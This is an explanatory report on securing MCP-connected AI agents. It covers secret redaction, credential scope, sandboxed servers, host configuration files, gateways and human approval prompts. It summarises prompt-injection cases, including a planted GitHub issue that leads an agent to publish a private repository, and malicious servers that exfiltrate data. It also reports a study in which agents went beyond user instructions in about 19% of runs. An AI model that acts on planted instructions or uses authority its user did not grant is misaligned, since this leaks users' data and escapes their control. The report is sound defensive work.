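A redactor that flags everything above 3.5 bits removes the key and leaves the password. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch `sunshine` would also catch `customer`, which scores 3 because its eight letters all differ. A string of $n$ characters can't score more than $\log_2 n$, so no eight-character password can exceed 3 bits, however random it is. High scores are also unreliable. The string `qwertyuiopasdfgh` follows keyboard order but scores 4, the same as the random key. The harmless 40-character identifiers that Git gives to commits typically score about 3.7.

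Field names can identify a secret that looks like ordinary text. A rule that redacts whatever follows `PGPASSWORD=` catches the password `sunshine`. But it misses "try sunshine for the database", and a broad rule for names containing "token" would also redact the value in `token_count=4096`.

Combining the methods reduces these errors. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared scanners on web application code rather than on agents. SecretFinder, which matches patterns without considering their context, flagged 1,402 harmless strings, many of them identifiers like those that build tools generate. SecretSifter, which combines provider patterns, field names, entropy and lists of harmless names, balanced precision and recall better than the other scanners that did not use a language model.

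### Using a model as the redactor

A language model can use the surrounding sentence to identify passwords. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in 2026, is small enough to run on a laptop and labels eight kinds of sensitive text, one of which covers passwords and keys. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn that it can miss unfamiliar formats and secrets split across surrounding syntax. It can also redact hashes and sample credentials that only look like secrets. They describe it as one layer of protection and not a guarantee.

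High test scores can overstate how well a model would detect secrets in logs. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.985 for a fine-tuned model. Half of the 3,000 strings in that test were secrets, a far higher proportion than a log would contain. If one string in 100 were a secret, a model that found every secret but wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless strings would raise about three false alarms for every two correct ones.

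### What redaction costs the agent and its user

Redaction can stop an agent from working by removing information the agent needs. Xia and Park measured this with SlotGuard, a program that rewrites the agent's transcript before it leaves the user's machine. SlotGuard replaces a secret with an invented value of the same format. It restores the real value when a local tool needs it, so the agent can use a credential that the model has never received.

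On 200 test tasks with four models, success rates were 93.5% to 100% without redaction and 89.5% to 100% with SlotGuard. They fell to between 20.5% and 38.5% with placeholders that only named the type of value, and to 2.5% with generic labels. Hiding only passwords would reduce success less than these figures suggest, because the programs also replaced file paths, and an agent can't open a file whose path it doesn't know. In a 12-task test that separated these effects, the success rate was 83.3% with SlotGuard but only 50% without the realistic stand-ins for secrets. That is too few tasks for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the form of a placeholder matters for secrets too.

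In the same study, 23.5% of 852 planted credentials still reached the transcript in a recoverable form when typed placeholders were used. These were the 200 credentials that the researchers had deliberately split into pieces. The full version of SlotGuard, which also tracks related fragments across a session, leaked none. Xia and Park planted the secrets themselves and did not test a determined attacker, so this result may not hold for agents in general.

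There is less evidence on commercial tools. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can remove credentials from a tool's output before the model receives it. Its announcement gives the delay, often under a millisecond in local tests, but no detection rate. Nobody appears to have published measurements of redaction or brokering in agents doing ordinary work for real users.

Redaction also makes debugging harder. If Dana's login fails, she can't tell from a log containing only `[REDACTED]` whether the password was out of date, cut short or followed by a stray space. Errico and colleagues suggest recording the type of secret, where it appeared and how the program detected it. SlotGuard replaces a value with the same substitute each time it appears in a session, so a developer can check whether two calls used the same password.

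### A hidden credential still works

Redacting a token or deleting it from a file doesn't revoke it. An agent can still misuse a credential that is hidden from it.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes an attack on users of GitHub's official MCP server that exposes private data without leaking the key. A user asks the agent to deal with the open issues in a public repository. An attacker has posted an issue there that tells the agent to read all of the project author's repositories and describe them in the public README file. The agent lists the repositories, opens a private one and publishes its contents. The server adds the key to each request as intended, and the key permits every step.

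Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own vault. They scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, up to a maximum of 25. They estimated that the vault reduced the threat from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the threat from connections with too many rights only from 20 to 15. These scores are expert judgements, but a vendor has little reason to understate how well its product works. If Dana moved her `admin` password into a faultless broker, a planted instruction could still get the agent to delete the orders table through it. If the account could only read orders, even a leaked password couldn't be used to delete the table.

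## How much can a connected tool do once it is running?

The rights of the `admin` account limit what Dana's agent can do to the order database, but not what the database server can do to her laptop, because the server is a program running there. An agent's authority over the machine and its authority over a service have different sources, so reducing one doesn't reduce the other.

### The process and the credential

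The database server runs with the rights of Dana's user account, so it can open her files, start other programs and connect to any address her machine can reach. The tool descriptions don't restrict any of this. A server that offers a single tool, `count_orders`, could upload her SSH keys as soon as it starts, before the model calls any tool. The MCP specification, which Canale and Soulis quote, warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution".

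*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious server for Google Maps. Its tool descriptions look harmless, but the function that fetches place details builds a different address from character codes and sends the request there instead of to Google. Errico and colleagues report a real case in which an unofficial server for the e-mail service Postmark sent the attackers a blind copy of every message. In both examples the model could have picked the right tool for a legitimate request, so making it resistant to prompt injection would not have helped.

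A credential gives authority at the service that accepts it. Dana's token works from any machine, so confining a program on her laptop doesn't change what the token allows.

### Effective authority

Several limits apply to a call that the agent makes through a server $s$, and the call succeeds only if it passes all of them. The agent's effective authority through that server is therefore an intersection:

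$$A_s = C_s \cap T_s \cap P_s \cap B_s$$

$C_s$ is the set of actions the credential permits, $T_s$ is the set the enabled tools can carry out, $P_s$ is the set the host's or organisation's policy allows, and $B_s$ is the set possible inside the sandbox. If a limit is missing, its set contains every action and does not affect the result.

The agent needs only one server that permits an action, so its total authority is the union over its servers:

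$$A = \bigcup_s A_s$$

Suppose Dana's token can read, comment on, merge into and delete all her repositories, and her editor has a rule against deleting repositories.

| Server | Credential permits | Enabled tools | Policy | Sandbox | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `files` | No credential; her user account applies | Read and write files in `/home/dana` | None | None | Read and change her files in `/home/dana` |
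| `code-host` | Read, comment, merge, delete | Read, comment, delete | No deletion | None on her machine | Read and comment |
| `database` | Everything in the database | Run any SQL statement | None | None | Read, change or drop any table |

On the code-hosting service, the agent can't merge because no enabled tool can do it, and it can't delete because of the rule. The database server has no such limits, so the agent can do anything there that the password allows. Connecting another server may add to what the agent can do overall but cannot reduce it, however carefully Dana restricts the new server.

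The intersection describes calls that an honest server carries out as requested. A malicious local server can ignore the tool list and the editor's policy because it doesn't have to wait for a call. Its limits are the sandbox, the permissions of Dana's user account and the full scope of any credential she has given it.

The calculation also fails if the agent can read the credential, as Dana's can through the `files` server. Her terminal agent also has a shell, so it could use her token to send its own request to the code-hosting service. That request would bypass the list of enabled tools and any rule that applies only to the server's tools, so the agent could merge and delete. A shell therefore counts as another server in the union, with the full scope of every credential it can read.

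### How reading and sending combine

An agent can use permitted actions in sequence to do things that no single action allows, so a list of those actions doesn't show everything it can do. Dana's database server can't publish anything and her code-hosting server has no access to the orders, yet an agent connected to both can copy the orders into a comment. The result of the first call enters the model's context, and the model can use it as an argument in the second. Errico and colleagues point out that separating systems on the network offers little protection when the agent is connected to each of them.

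The number of tool pairs that could leak private data grows quickly as tools are added. If $r$ tools can read private data and $w$ tools can send data out, there are $r \times w$ such pairs. Dana can read private data from her files, her repositories and the database, and can send it out through comments, which makes three pairs. If she connects her e-mail, with one tool for reading messages and another for sending them, she has four ways to read and two to send, or eight pairs.

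Some tools can send data even though they seem only to read it. For example, an agent using a tool that fetches web pages can put private data in the address it requests, and the website's owner will receive it.

Dana could prevent the leak by splitting the connections between two agents. One would handle public issues without access to private data, and the other would query the database without being able to post anything. She would then have to maintain an extra configuration and move information between the agents herself whenever a task needed both.

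### What the growth in action tools means

The earlier finding that state-changing tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein measured usage by package downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the study, and counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Someone who downloaded a browser server only to read pages would therefore also add to the count for its clicking tools.

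Developers had published tools of which 36% could change something, so the popular servers contain far more such tools than the typical one. The 65% shows that more people are installing servers that could change data, but it doesn't measure the share of agents' actions that do.

Browser and computer control accounted for much of the growth. Stein argues that these general-purpose tools are harder to govern than narrow ones, because a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious use and risk, while a browser can download either a needed file or malware. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of how much they can do. A single tool on Dana's database server can drop every table if it accepts any SQL statement.

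Many of the tools an agent receives are unnecessary for its task. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that offers the same tools in every session. When they asked it to summarise a document, it had 15 tools, including a command shell, but used only one of them. Their measure, the ratio of tools used to tools offered, was 1/15, or 0.067.

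An agent may also call more tools than it needs. *OverAct* (2026) divides the number of tools an agent called by the smallest number that would have done the job. A ratio of 1 means the agent called no more tools than necessary, but it may still have skipped a necessary tool and called an unnecessary one.

### Servers that strangers can reach

Whoever runs a remote server must also control who can call it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports finding 640 working MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. Of the 414 tested, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth.

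Some of the 380 servers used API keys or fixed tokens, so the 91.8% overstates the share with no authentication. In the one scan that recorded the difference, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without a credential. The 91.8% is probably also too high for internet-facing servers in general. Padilla did not test servers that answered the first request with an authentication error, so those with working logins were more likely to be missing from the sample.

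Across the 640 servers, he counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no authentication. Anyone who found such a tool could run programs on the server's machine with whatever rights the operator had given the process. He identified the tools from their names, descriptions and parameters, and sent only harmless test commands. A few servers with many tools each could account for a large part of the total.

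The audit excluded local servers, such as two of Dana's, which outsiders can't reach over the network. One researcher did the audit. Of the 464 servers in one scan, 193 were gone three days later, so the percentages may not apply to long-running company servers. But the audit shows that people put shell tools on the internet without requiring a login.

### Servers that change after installation

Dana's agent can gain new abilities even if she doesn't change her configuration. Because the file doesn't specify versions, `npx` may run a newer release of the database server than the one she examined. The operator of her remote server can change its code at any time. A server can also change its list of tools while the agent is connected.

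The protocol lets a server notify the host when the list changes. Padilla's scanner requested each list twice and flagged changes the server had not announced. Security researchers call it a rug pull when a server gains users' trust and then becomes malicious.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the version history of the public MCP registry. Developers can list a server there without a security review by proving they own a GitHub repository or domain, according to Errico and colleagues. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version by August 2026, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network addresses.

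Of the 8,900 servers, 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Most of these changes were less alarming than the term suggests. On about nine in ten of these servers, the description had been rewritten, which may only mean that a spelling mistake was corrected.

A change of host is more serious. Kraishan found that 370 servers (4.2%) had moved a remote address to a different host while keeping their name. He thinks most of the moves were routine and does not claim that any were malicious. But an application that relies on the name can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

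The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census could not detect a server that replaced a read-only tool with one that deletes data. It is therefore unknown how often servers' capabilities change. An initial review may also become outdated quickly, because at least half of the servers that changed did so within a day of their first release.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. The findings came from an automated scanner that was right in 56% of the cases Kraishan checked by hand. He suggests that careless maintenance may explain both the changes and the weaknesses. These changes are a reason to look more closely at a server, but weak evidence that it is dangerous.

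### When agents exceed their instructions

An agent may also use its authority for something nobody asked it to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. In one task, the user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix but used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

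Researchers collected 44 documented cases in which agents overstepped their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specified what the user wanted, what counted as finishing, and which actions would exceed the instruction. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three host programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and host. Reasoning effort made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The host mattered for some models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its instructions in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's development kit and 18.9% with Anthropic's.

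The agents could take the forbidden actions because the researchers had deliberately not used access controls to block them. The 19.2% therefore measures how often agents used authority that the system had given them but the user had not, rather than how often they broke through a permission check.

The rate is likely to be higher than on ordinary requests, because the tasks came from known failures and included pressures that might lead an agent to overstep. But the model that judged the runs looked only for the actions listed for each task, and would have missed any others. A human reviewer agreed with 97 of 100 of its decisions.

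In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the task contained a malicious instruction (17.6%). Even a filter that caught every prompt injection would not prevent the failures that happen under ordinary pressures.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The gap may partly reflect differences between the tasks in which agents asked and those in which they didn't. The simulated user also refused every proposal that exceeded the instruction, while a real person might approve one by mistake.

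### Narrower credentials

A narrower credential makes an unauthorised action fail at the service, whatever the reason the agent attempted it. Dana could have the database administrator create a separate account for the agent. In PostgreSQL, the commands might be:

```sql
CREATE ROLE order_reader LOGIN PASSWORD 'A-NEW-PASSWORD';
GRANT SELECT (id, status, placed_on) ON orders TO order_reader;
```

The new account can read three columns of one table. It can't delete orders, and it can't read customers' addresses unless someone has granted wider rights to all accounts. The database enforces these limits, so they hold even if the agent finds the account's password and connects through its shell. They protect Dana only if she also removes the `admin` password from every place the agent can read.

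Limiting an agent to three columns adds an account and a password to manage, and the agent will fail at any task that needs a fourth. Somebody then has to decide whether to widen the access. Some services don't allow a suitable limit. With the remote servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed, for example, agents had the same access as the user who authorised them.

There is little experimental evidence on how much it helps to narrow an agent's access. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compared broad limits with task-specific ones on six tasks, using one small model. The results supported task-specific limits, but they are hard to generalise because the model had little exposure to the attacks and performed poorly on the tasks. An earlier pilot test revealed a gap in this approach when the agent made a legitimate payment twice. A rule that allows payments to a certain landlord doesn't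 limit their number, so preventing the second one requires a record of what the agent has already paid.

### Fewer enabled tools

Removing tools from the host's list is easier than changing a credential because it needs no help from the service's administrator. Sidik and Rokach automated the removal with AgentWarden, a program that classifies the user's first request and gives the agent a list of tools for that type of task. It also blocks the other tools in the agent's settings and checks each call before the agent carries it out.

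For summarization tasks, AgentWarden reduced OpenClaw's 15 tools to four. It removed the shell, but the remaining tools could still read files and fetch web pages. An agent with both abilities could leak a private file by fetching a web address that includes the file's contents.

AgentWarden did little to stop prompt injection. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark, attacks succeeded in 90.3% of 949 cases without AgentWarden and in 88.9% with it. The banking tasks showed no improvement. The attacks hid instructions in e-mails, files and other content, and could often succeed with tools that the agent was still allowed to use. For example, an agent needs the payment tool if its task requires sending a payment.

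AgentWarden blocked every shell command in a separate test of 500 tasks. This was expected because a rule prohibited them, so the result is little evidence of how well it blocks other attacks. An agent under the same rule also could not do work that needs a shell.

In that test, AgentWarden wrongly blocked about 22 harmless file operations. It had little effect on normal tasks in AgentDojo, where the success rate fell from 90.7% to 89.7%, and its checks took an average of 340 milliseconds per call. About 12% of sessions did not fit a known type and received only read access, so the agent might be unable to complete an unclear request.

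Dana could achieve part of this by manually disabling the tools she never uses. She would have to do so in both applications and check again when a server adds a tool. Disabling a tool in the host does not limit what the server's process can do by itself, and an agent with a shell and a readable credential can still bypass the restriction.

### Pinned versions

Pinning means naming the exact release to run. Dana would replace `@example/database-server` with, for example, `@example/database-server@1.4.2`. A later, malicious release would not reach her machine unless she changed the version number.

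A pinned package may still download other packages without fixed versions. Kraishan's scanner found unpinned or unverified dependencies in about 3% of the servers whose code it examined. Pinning also doesn't help if the chosen release was malicious from the start.

Dana can't pin the code of a remote server, because its operator decides what runs. Kraishan recommends that applications remember a server's host and a digital fingerprint of each package when the user first accepts them, and report any later change. He also wants the registry to record tool definitions and require new consent when a server changes hosts. He did not test these measures, so their effect on attacks and the number of warnings they would produce are unknown.

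Pinning delays security fixes as well as attacks. Someone has to follow new releases, decide which ones are safe and update the version number in both of Dana's configuration files. If nobody does this, the agent may keep running a version with a publicly known flaw.

### Declared permissions enforced by a sandbox

A sandbox can limit the server's process directly. Bühler and colleagues modeled their system, AgentBound, on Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs. Each server has a manifest listing the resources it may use, such as particular files, network connections or secrets. AgentBound runs the server in a sandbox and blocks access to anything the manifest doesn't allow, without requiring changes to the server's code.

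For example, the fake Google Maps server's manifest would permit connections to Google's map service but not to the attacker's address. The sandbox would therefore block the server's attempt to contact the attacker, even if neither the model nor the user had noticed anything wrong.

Writing manifests by hand would be laborious, so Bühler and colleagues generated them from source code for the 296 most popular servers they could identify. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers for review. Those who responded judged 80.9% correct as they were, but developers who didn't respond may have had servers that were harder to describe.

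If a manifest leaves out a necessary permission, the server will fail at some tasks, and if it includes an unnecessary one, the sandbox will allow more than it should. Automatic generation can also go wrong when the source code is malicious, because the attacker's address may look like something the server needs, and a person still has to recognise that it doesn't belong.

AgentBound blocked most of the attacks in several malicious servers and added an average of 0.6 milliseconds of delay. The main remaining burden is that someone must review each manifest and revise it when a new release needs different permissions.

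The sandbox can't distinguish good from bad uses of a permission the server needs. Dana's database server must connect to the order database, so AgentBound would allow a connection that carries a command to delete the table. AgentBound also can't confine her code-hosting server, which runs on a machine she doesn't control. For both servers, she depends on the rights that each service attaches to her credentials.

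## How do settings and controls differ between applications, and why does it matter?

Several limits on Dana's agent, such as disabled tools and pinned versions, exist only in the settings of a host application. MCP standardises the messages between a host and a server, but it doesn't specify where a host keeps its list of servers, which of two conflicting entries applies, or how a person can stop a call. Each host's developers decide these things, so they can differ between the two hosts Dana uses.

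### Where applications keep their server lists

Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) each read one list for the user and another for the project. The locations below come from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation and Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference*, which also lists the files VS Code can import from other applications.

| Application | User's list | Project's list |
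|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `~/.claude.json` | `.mcp.json` |
| VS Code, own format | `mcp.json` in the user profile | `.vscode/mcp.json` |
| VS Code, GitHub Copilot format | `~/.copilot/mcp-config.json` | `.mcp.json` |
| Cursor | `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | `.cursor/mcp.json` |

Claude Desktop uses `claude_desktop_config.json`, and Windsurf uses `~/.codeium/windsurf/mcp_config.json`. OpenAI's Codex lists its servers in `~/.codex/config.toml`, according to Canale and Soulis, so a program that reads only JSON would miss them.

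A server entry that works in one configuration file may fail in another. VS Code's own format lists servers under `servers` and refers to an environment variable as `${env:DB_PASSWORD}`, while the Copilot format uses `mcpServers` and `${DB_PASSWORD}`. Only VS Code's own format can specify that a server runs in a sandbox. Dana's entry for her code-hosting service has a `url` but no `type`. If she copied it into Claude Code unchanged, Claude Code would treat it as a faulty local server and skip it.

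The formats also handle secrets differently. VS Code can ask for a secret when a server first starts and then store it securely. But it doesn't make servers that depend on this feature available in sessions that run on Copilot's own agent program. A developer who wants the server in both kinds of session has to use another method, such as an environment variable or OAuth.

### Which entry applies

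Users can add servers to Claude Code at three levels. A local entry, the default, applies to one user in one project and is stored in `~/.claude.json` under the project's path. A project entry, stored in `.mcp.json`, applies to everyone who works on the project. A user entry applies to all of one person's projects. If the same server name appears at more than one level, the local entry takes precedence, followed by the project entry and then the user entry. Claude Code uses the whole entry from the highest-precedence level and doesn't merge in fields from the others.

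Suppose Dana's team replaces the `admin` account with `order_reader` in the project's file. If Dana once added her own `database` server to that project using `admin`, her local entry takes precedence and her agent still logs in as `admin`. Claude Code warns about entries that share a name but have different endpoints. The two `database` entries could start the same program and differ only in the account, so the warning may not appear.

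Conversely, if Dana has set up `order_reader` at the user level and downloads a project with its own `database` entry, the project's entry replaces hers there. Microsoft's reference for VS Code gives no order of precedence and advises users to give each server a unique name.

Claude Code asks for approval before using servers from a project's `.mcp.json`, and a freshly downloaded project can't approve its own servers. In non-interactive runs, which scripts often start, Claude Code loads these servers without asking. This is risky because a project file can refer to the user's environment variables. A malicious file could send a password to an attacker's server by putting `${DB_PASSWORD}` in a header. Claude Code treats a set of well-known credential variables, such as `NPM_TOKEN`, as empty in the addresses and headers of remote servers, but it expands other variables normally.

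### What 1,723 open-source applications do

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) measured how widely host applications differ. The researchers searched GitHub with 46 queries and removed repositories with fewer than ten stars or less than 10 KB of content. GPT-5 then sorted the remaining 6,994 candidates into applications, servers, development kits, documentation and unrelated projects. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 65 of the 68 candidates they had sorted by hand. It found 19 of the 21 applications in that sample and labelled nothing else as an application.

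The researchers then read 50 applications by hand to develop categories, which a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, applied to the full set of 1,723. Its labels were correct in 98.3% of cases for the original 50 and 96.5% for another 30 that the researchers checked afterwards. The second figure is the better guide to the model's accuracy because the researchers developed the categories from the original 50. When the model answered "unsure", they resolved most cases by hand and excluded the rest, at most 2.1% for any question, from the percentages.

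| Feature | Share of applications | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Server list in a file | 85.2% | A JSON, YAML or TOML file, with or without a database |
| Logging | 90.8% | Records of at least part of the process of connecting to servers and calling tools |
| Allowlist | 77.2% | A list or switch, controlled by the user, that can stop a server or tool from running |
| Approval gate | 37.2% | A step that holds a tool call until the user allows or denies it |
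| No active gate | 20.0% | Neither an allowlist nor an approval gate |

Among applications that used files, 30.7% named the file `mcp.json` and 12.8% used the next most common name, `mcp_servers.json`. Almost a third of the names didn't contain "mcp". A scanner can look for JavaScript dependencies by searching for `package.json`, but no single filename leads to all MCP servers. Searching for configuration files would also miss the 14.8% of applications that kept their server list only in a database (including browser storage).

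The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was logging and an allowlist without an approval gate. NextChat, a chat application, logs each tool call and runs it without user approval, while ChatMCP opens a dialog that the user must answer before the call runs. The categories are broad. An on/off switch for a server counts as an allowlist, and an application counts as having an approval gate even if users can turn off the prompts.

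These are counts of applications, not of users or tool calls, so a project with ten stars counts as much as one with millions of users. The sample also excludes closed-source hosts such as Claude Desktop. The popular hosts that Li and Gao surveyed ask for confirmation by default, so most tool calls may go through an application with a confirmation step.

The sample consists of assistants for end users (68.7%), tools for testing servers (21.6%) and infrastructure such as proxies (9.7%). Testing tools and infrastructure may not need an approval dialog, but they don't account for most of the applications that lack one. Even if every application with a dialog were an assistant, only about 54% of assistants would have one.

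### Where Dana has to look for one token

Suppose Dana uses Cursor as her editor, her code-hosting token has leaked, and she has defined all three servers at every level for one project. The token would appear in five entries across four files.

| File | Entries with the token |
|---|---|
| `~/.cursor/mcp.json` | 1 |
| `.cursor/mcp.json` in the project | 1 |
| `~/.claude.json` | 2 (one for all projects, one for this project) |
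| `.mcp.json` in the project | 1 |

The three servers have 15 entries between them, and the token and the database password together have ten copies. Each additional project adds two files and three places for the token. For $p$ projects, the number of files $F$ and the number of places $E$ are:

$$F = 2 + 2p, \qquad E = 2 + 3p$$

With five projects, that makes 12 files and 17 places. Few people would use every level in every project, so 17 is a maximum for these lists. But Dana still has to open all 12 files to find out which contain the token.

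The secret may also be in each project's saved approvals, a shell start-up file, chat logs and Git history. Microsoft's *Add and manage MCP servers in VS Code* explains that the Settings Sync feature can copy server configurations between devices, so VS Code users can have more copies on other computers.

Dana revokes the token in only one place, the code-hosting service. After that, any entry she forgets to update merely fails to connect. For servers that use OAuth, removing the server from Claude Code deletes the stored tokens but doesn't revoke them. To revoke them, she has to run `claude mcp logout` before removing the server, and this works only if the service supports revocation.

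### Rules and approvals that stay in one application

If Dana disables the repository deletion tool in Cursor, it is still available in Claude Code. Some settings don't apply throughout a single application either. When she turns off a server in Claude Code's `/mcp` panel, it stays off only in the current project. VS Code stores whether a server is on or off separately from `mcp.json`, so a colleague reviewing that file can't tell which servers are active.

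Approvals don't carry over either, but this is less dangerous. If Dana has approved a command in Claude Code, she only has to answer another prompt in Cursor, whereas if she has prohibited one in Cursor, the agent in Claude Code may still run it.

Turning on one control can also turn off another. VS Code automatically approves tool calls to a server that runs in its sandbox, because the sandbox limits what the server can reach. But a sandbox can't stop Dana's database server from deleting a table, so there would still be a reason to ask for approval.

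### What an inventory finds

An organisation has to know which agents its employees use before it can align the agents' settings. A list of installed software would include Cursor and Claude Code, but not a home-made agent that is only a script. Network monitoring can show a connection to a model provider, but not which program on an employee's laptop opened it, and it can't detect a model that runs locally.

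Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a Windows program that checks each laptop every hour. It combines information about installed programs, configuration files, network connections and running processes. It looks for a program that is connected to a model provider and also runs shell commands, because ordinary automation can run shell commands too.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 synthetic agents and on copies of the agent scripts that instead contacted services unrelated to AI. Agent Detector flagged none of the copies and found every agent in most of the five runs. Two simpler rules, based only on behaviour, flagged all the copies. The test used one workstation, and Canale and Soulis had corrected two of the program's rules after earlier versions failed on the same cases, so the program may do worse on unfamiliar agents.

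An agent that was active only intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. If each hourly scan had an independent one-in-three chance, such an agent would escape all eight scans in a working day about 4% of the time:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^8 \approx 0.04$$

Agent Detector missed agents that ran for only a few seconds and agents inside WSL 2, the Linux environment in Windows. An inventory also can't show what an agent is allowed to do.

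### What central settings control

Administrators can set rules for every copy of an application. With Claude Code, they can place a file called `managed-mcp.json` in a system folder, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux. Claude Code then ignores the servers that users have added and loads the ones in that file, as Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization* explains. The file shouldn't contain keys, because anyone who uses the machine can read it.

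A less strict option is an allowlist, which can identify servers by address, command or name. Anthropic warns that a name is not a security control, since a user can call any server `github`. Commands must match exactly, including every argument. If the list contains the command for Dana's database server with a pinned version, Claude Code will refuse the unpinned command. An administrator can therefore enforce pinning for everyone, but has to update the list for each new release. If the list contains only the unpinned command, Dana can't pin the version.

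Claude Code combines server allowlists from every level, including the user's own settings, so users can add to the organisation's list unless an administrator turns this off. It always combines denylists, and nothing overrides a match on one. A separate setting locks the rules on what an agent may do without asking, so an organisation can control which servers are allowed and still leave these permissions to each user.

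An update can change what a rule does. Before version 2.1.259 of Claude Code, an allowlist also filtered the servers in the organisation's own `managed-mcp.json`. Now most of those servers load even if they aren't on the allowlist. Any of them that administrators had used the allowlist to block would start after the update without notice.

None of these settings affects Cursor. Organisations manage server access in VS Code through GitHub policies. Claude Desktop and Claude Code both have a setting called `managedMcpServers`, but the formats are incompatible. Even for Claude Code, a settings file on Dana's laptop doesn't apply to cloud sessions. Anthropic says these sessions receive only the managed settings that come from its servers.

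Central settings can also cause confusing failures. When a new rule blocks a server that Dana already uses, the server disappears from Claude Code's list without explanation. She may try to fix a connection that her organisation has deliberately blocked.

### How a gateway works

A gateway is one service through which all tool calls pass. Cursor and Claude Code would each have a single entry with the gateway's address, in place of separate entries for the code-hosting service and the database. A call would typically work like this:

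1. Dana signs in to the gateway, and her application asks it for tools. The gateway returns only the tools that her role allows.
2. The model chooses a tool, and the application sends the call to the gateway.
3. The gateway checks the call against the organisation's rules. Under the current version of MCP, the request headers name the tool, but to check the arguments, such as which repository the agent wants to change, the gateway has to read the body.
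4. The gateway adds the credential for the service and forwards the call.
5. It records the result and returns it to the application.

Both applications now follow the same rules, and a new token has to be entered in only one place. The gateway acts as a broker for the whole organisation.

A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. Dana's `files` server exchanges messages with the host on her machine, so its calls never reach the gateway. An agent can also bypass the gateway with a shell command, or through a project file that sets up a direct connection to the service. To prevent this, the organisation would have to restrict the servers in each application, confine the shell and configure the services to accept connections only from the gateway. In Claude Code, an allowlist entry that gives the gateway's address without a path permits every server behind that address, so the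 gateway has to control which of them Dana may use.

The gateway receives the tool call but not the conversation that led to it. If Dana's role allows deletion, the gateway can't distinguish a repository deletion she requested from one caused by a planted instruction. It also has no record of whether she approved the call in her editor, unless the editor sends that information.

Storing all credentials in the gateway makes a break-in there more damaging. If 200 developers each have two credentials, an intruder who controls the gateway can use all 400, while a thief with Dana's laptop can use only her two.

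If the gateway fails, every agent loses the tools behind it, even though the services still work. A mistake in its rules can block work or permit too much across the whole organisation. A second gateway on standby would help with outages, but it would need access to the same credentials, which gives an intruder another place to attack.

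## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Dana knows whether she asked for a particular action, which is information a gateway lacks. An approval prompt lets her stop an unwanted action, but it protects her only if she reads it and understands what the action will do.

### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published the figure in August, a week before it began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a classifier automatically checks each action, replacing most prompts. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. But when Claude Code describes how it intends to carry out a task and asks for approval, users reject 39% of its proposals.

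Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading, but it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That concession weakens the inference a good deal. Let $d$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $h$ the share of dangerous prompts that a user rejects, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that the user rejects for other reasons. The approval rate $R$ is:

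$$R = 1 - \left[d\,h + (1-d)\,f\right]$$

When dangerous prompts are rare, a user's approval rate is almost useless for measuring how well they catch them. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 3% of the harmless ones. A user who catches every dangerous prompt would approve 96.9% of all prompts, compared with 97.0% for a user who catches none.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness, because people have more reasons to reject a plan than a permission prompt. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The 39% suggests that users do read plans, but it doesn't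 show how many permission prompts they should have rejected. Measuring that requires planting dangerous requests and counting how many users refuse.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this through a research company, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

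The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

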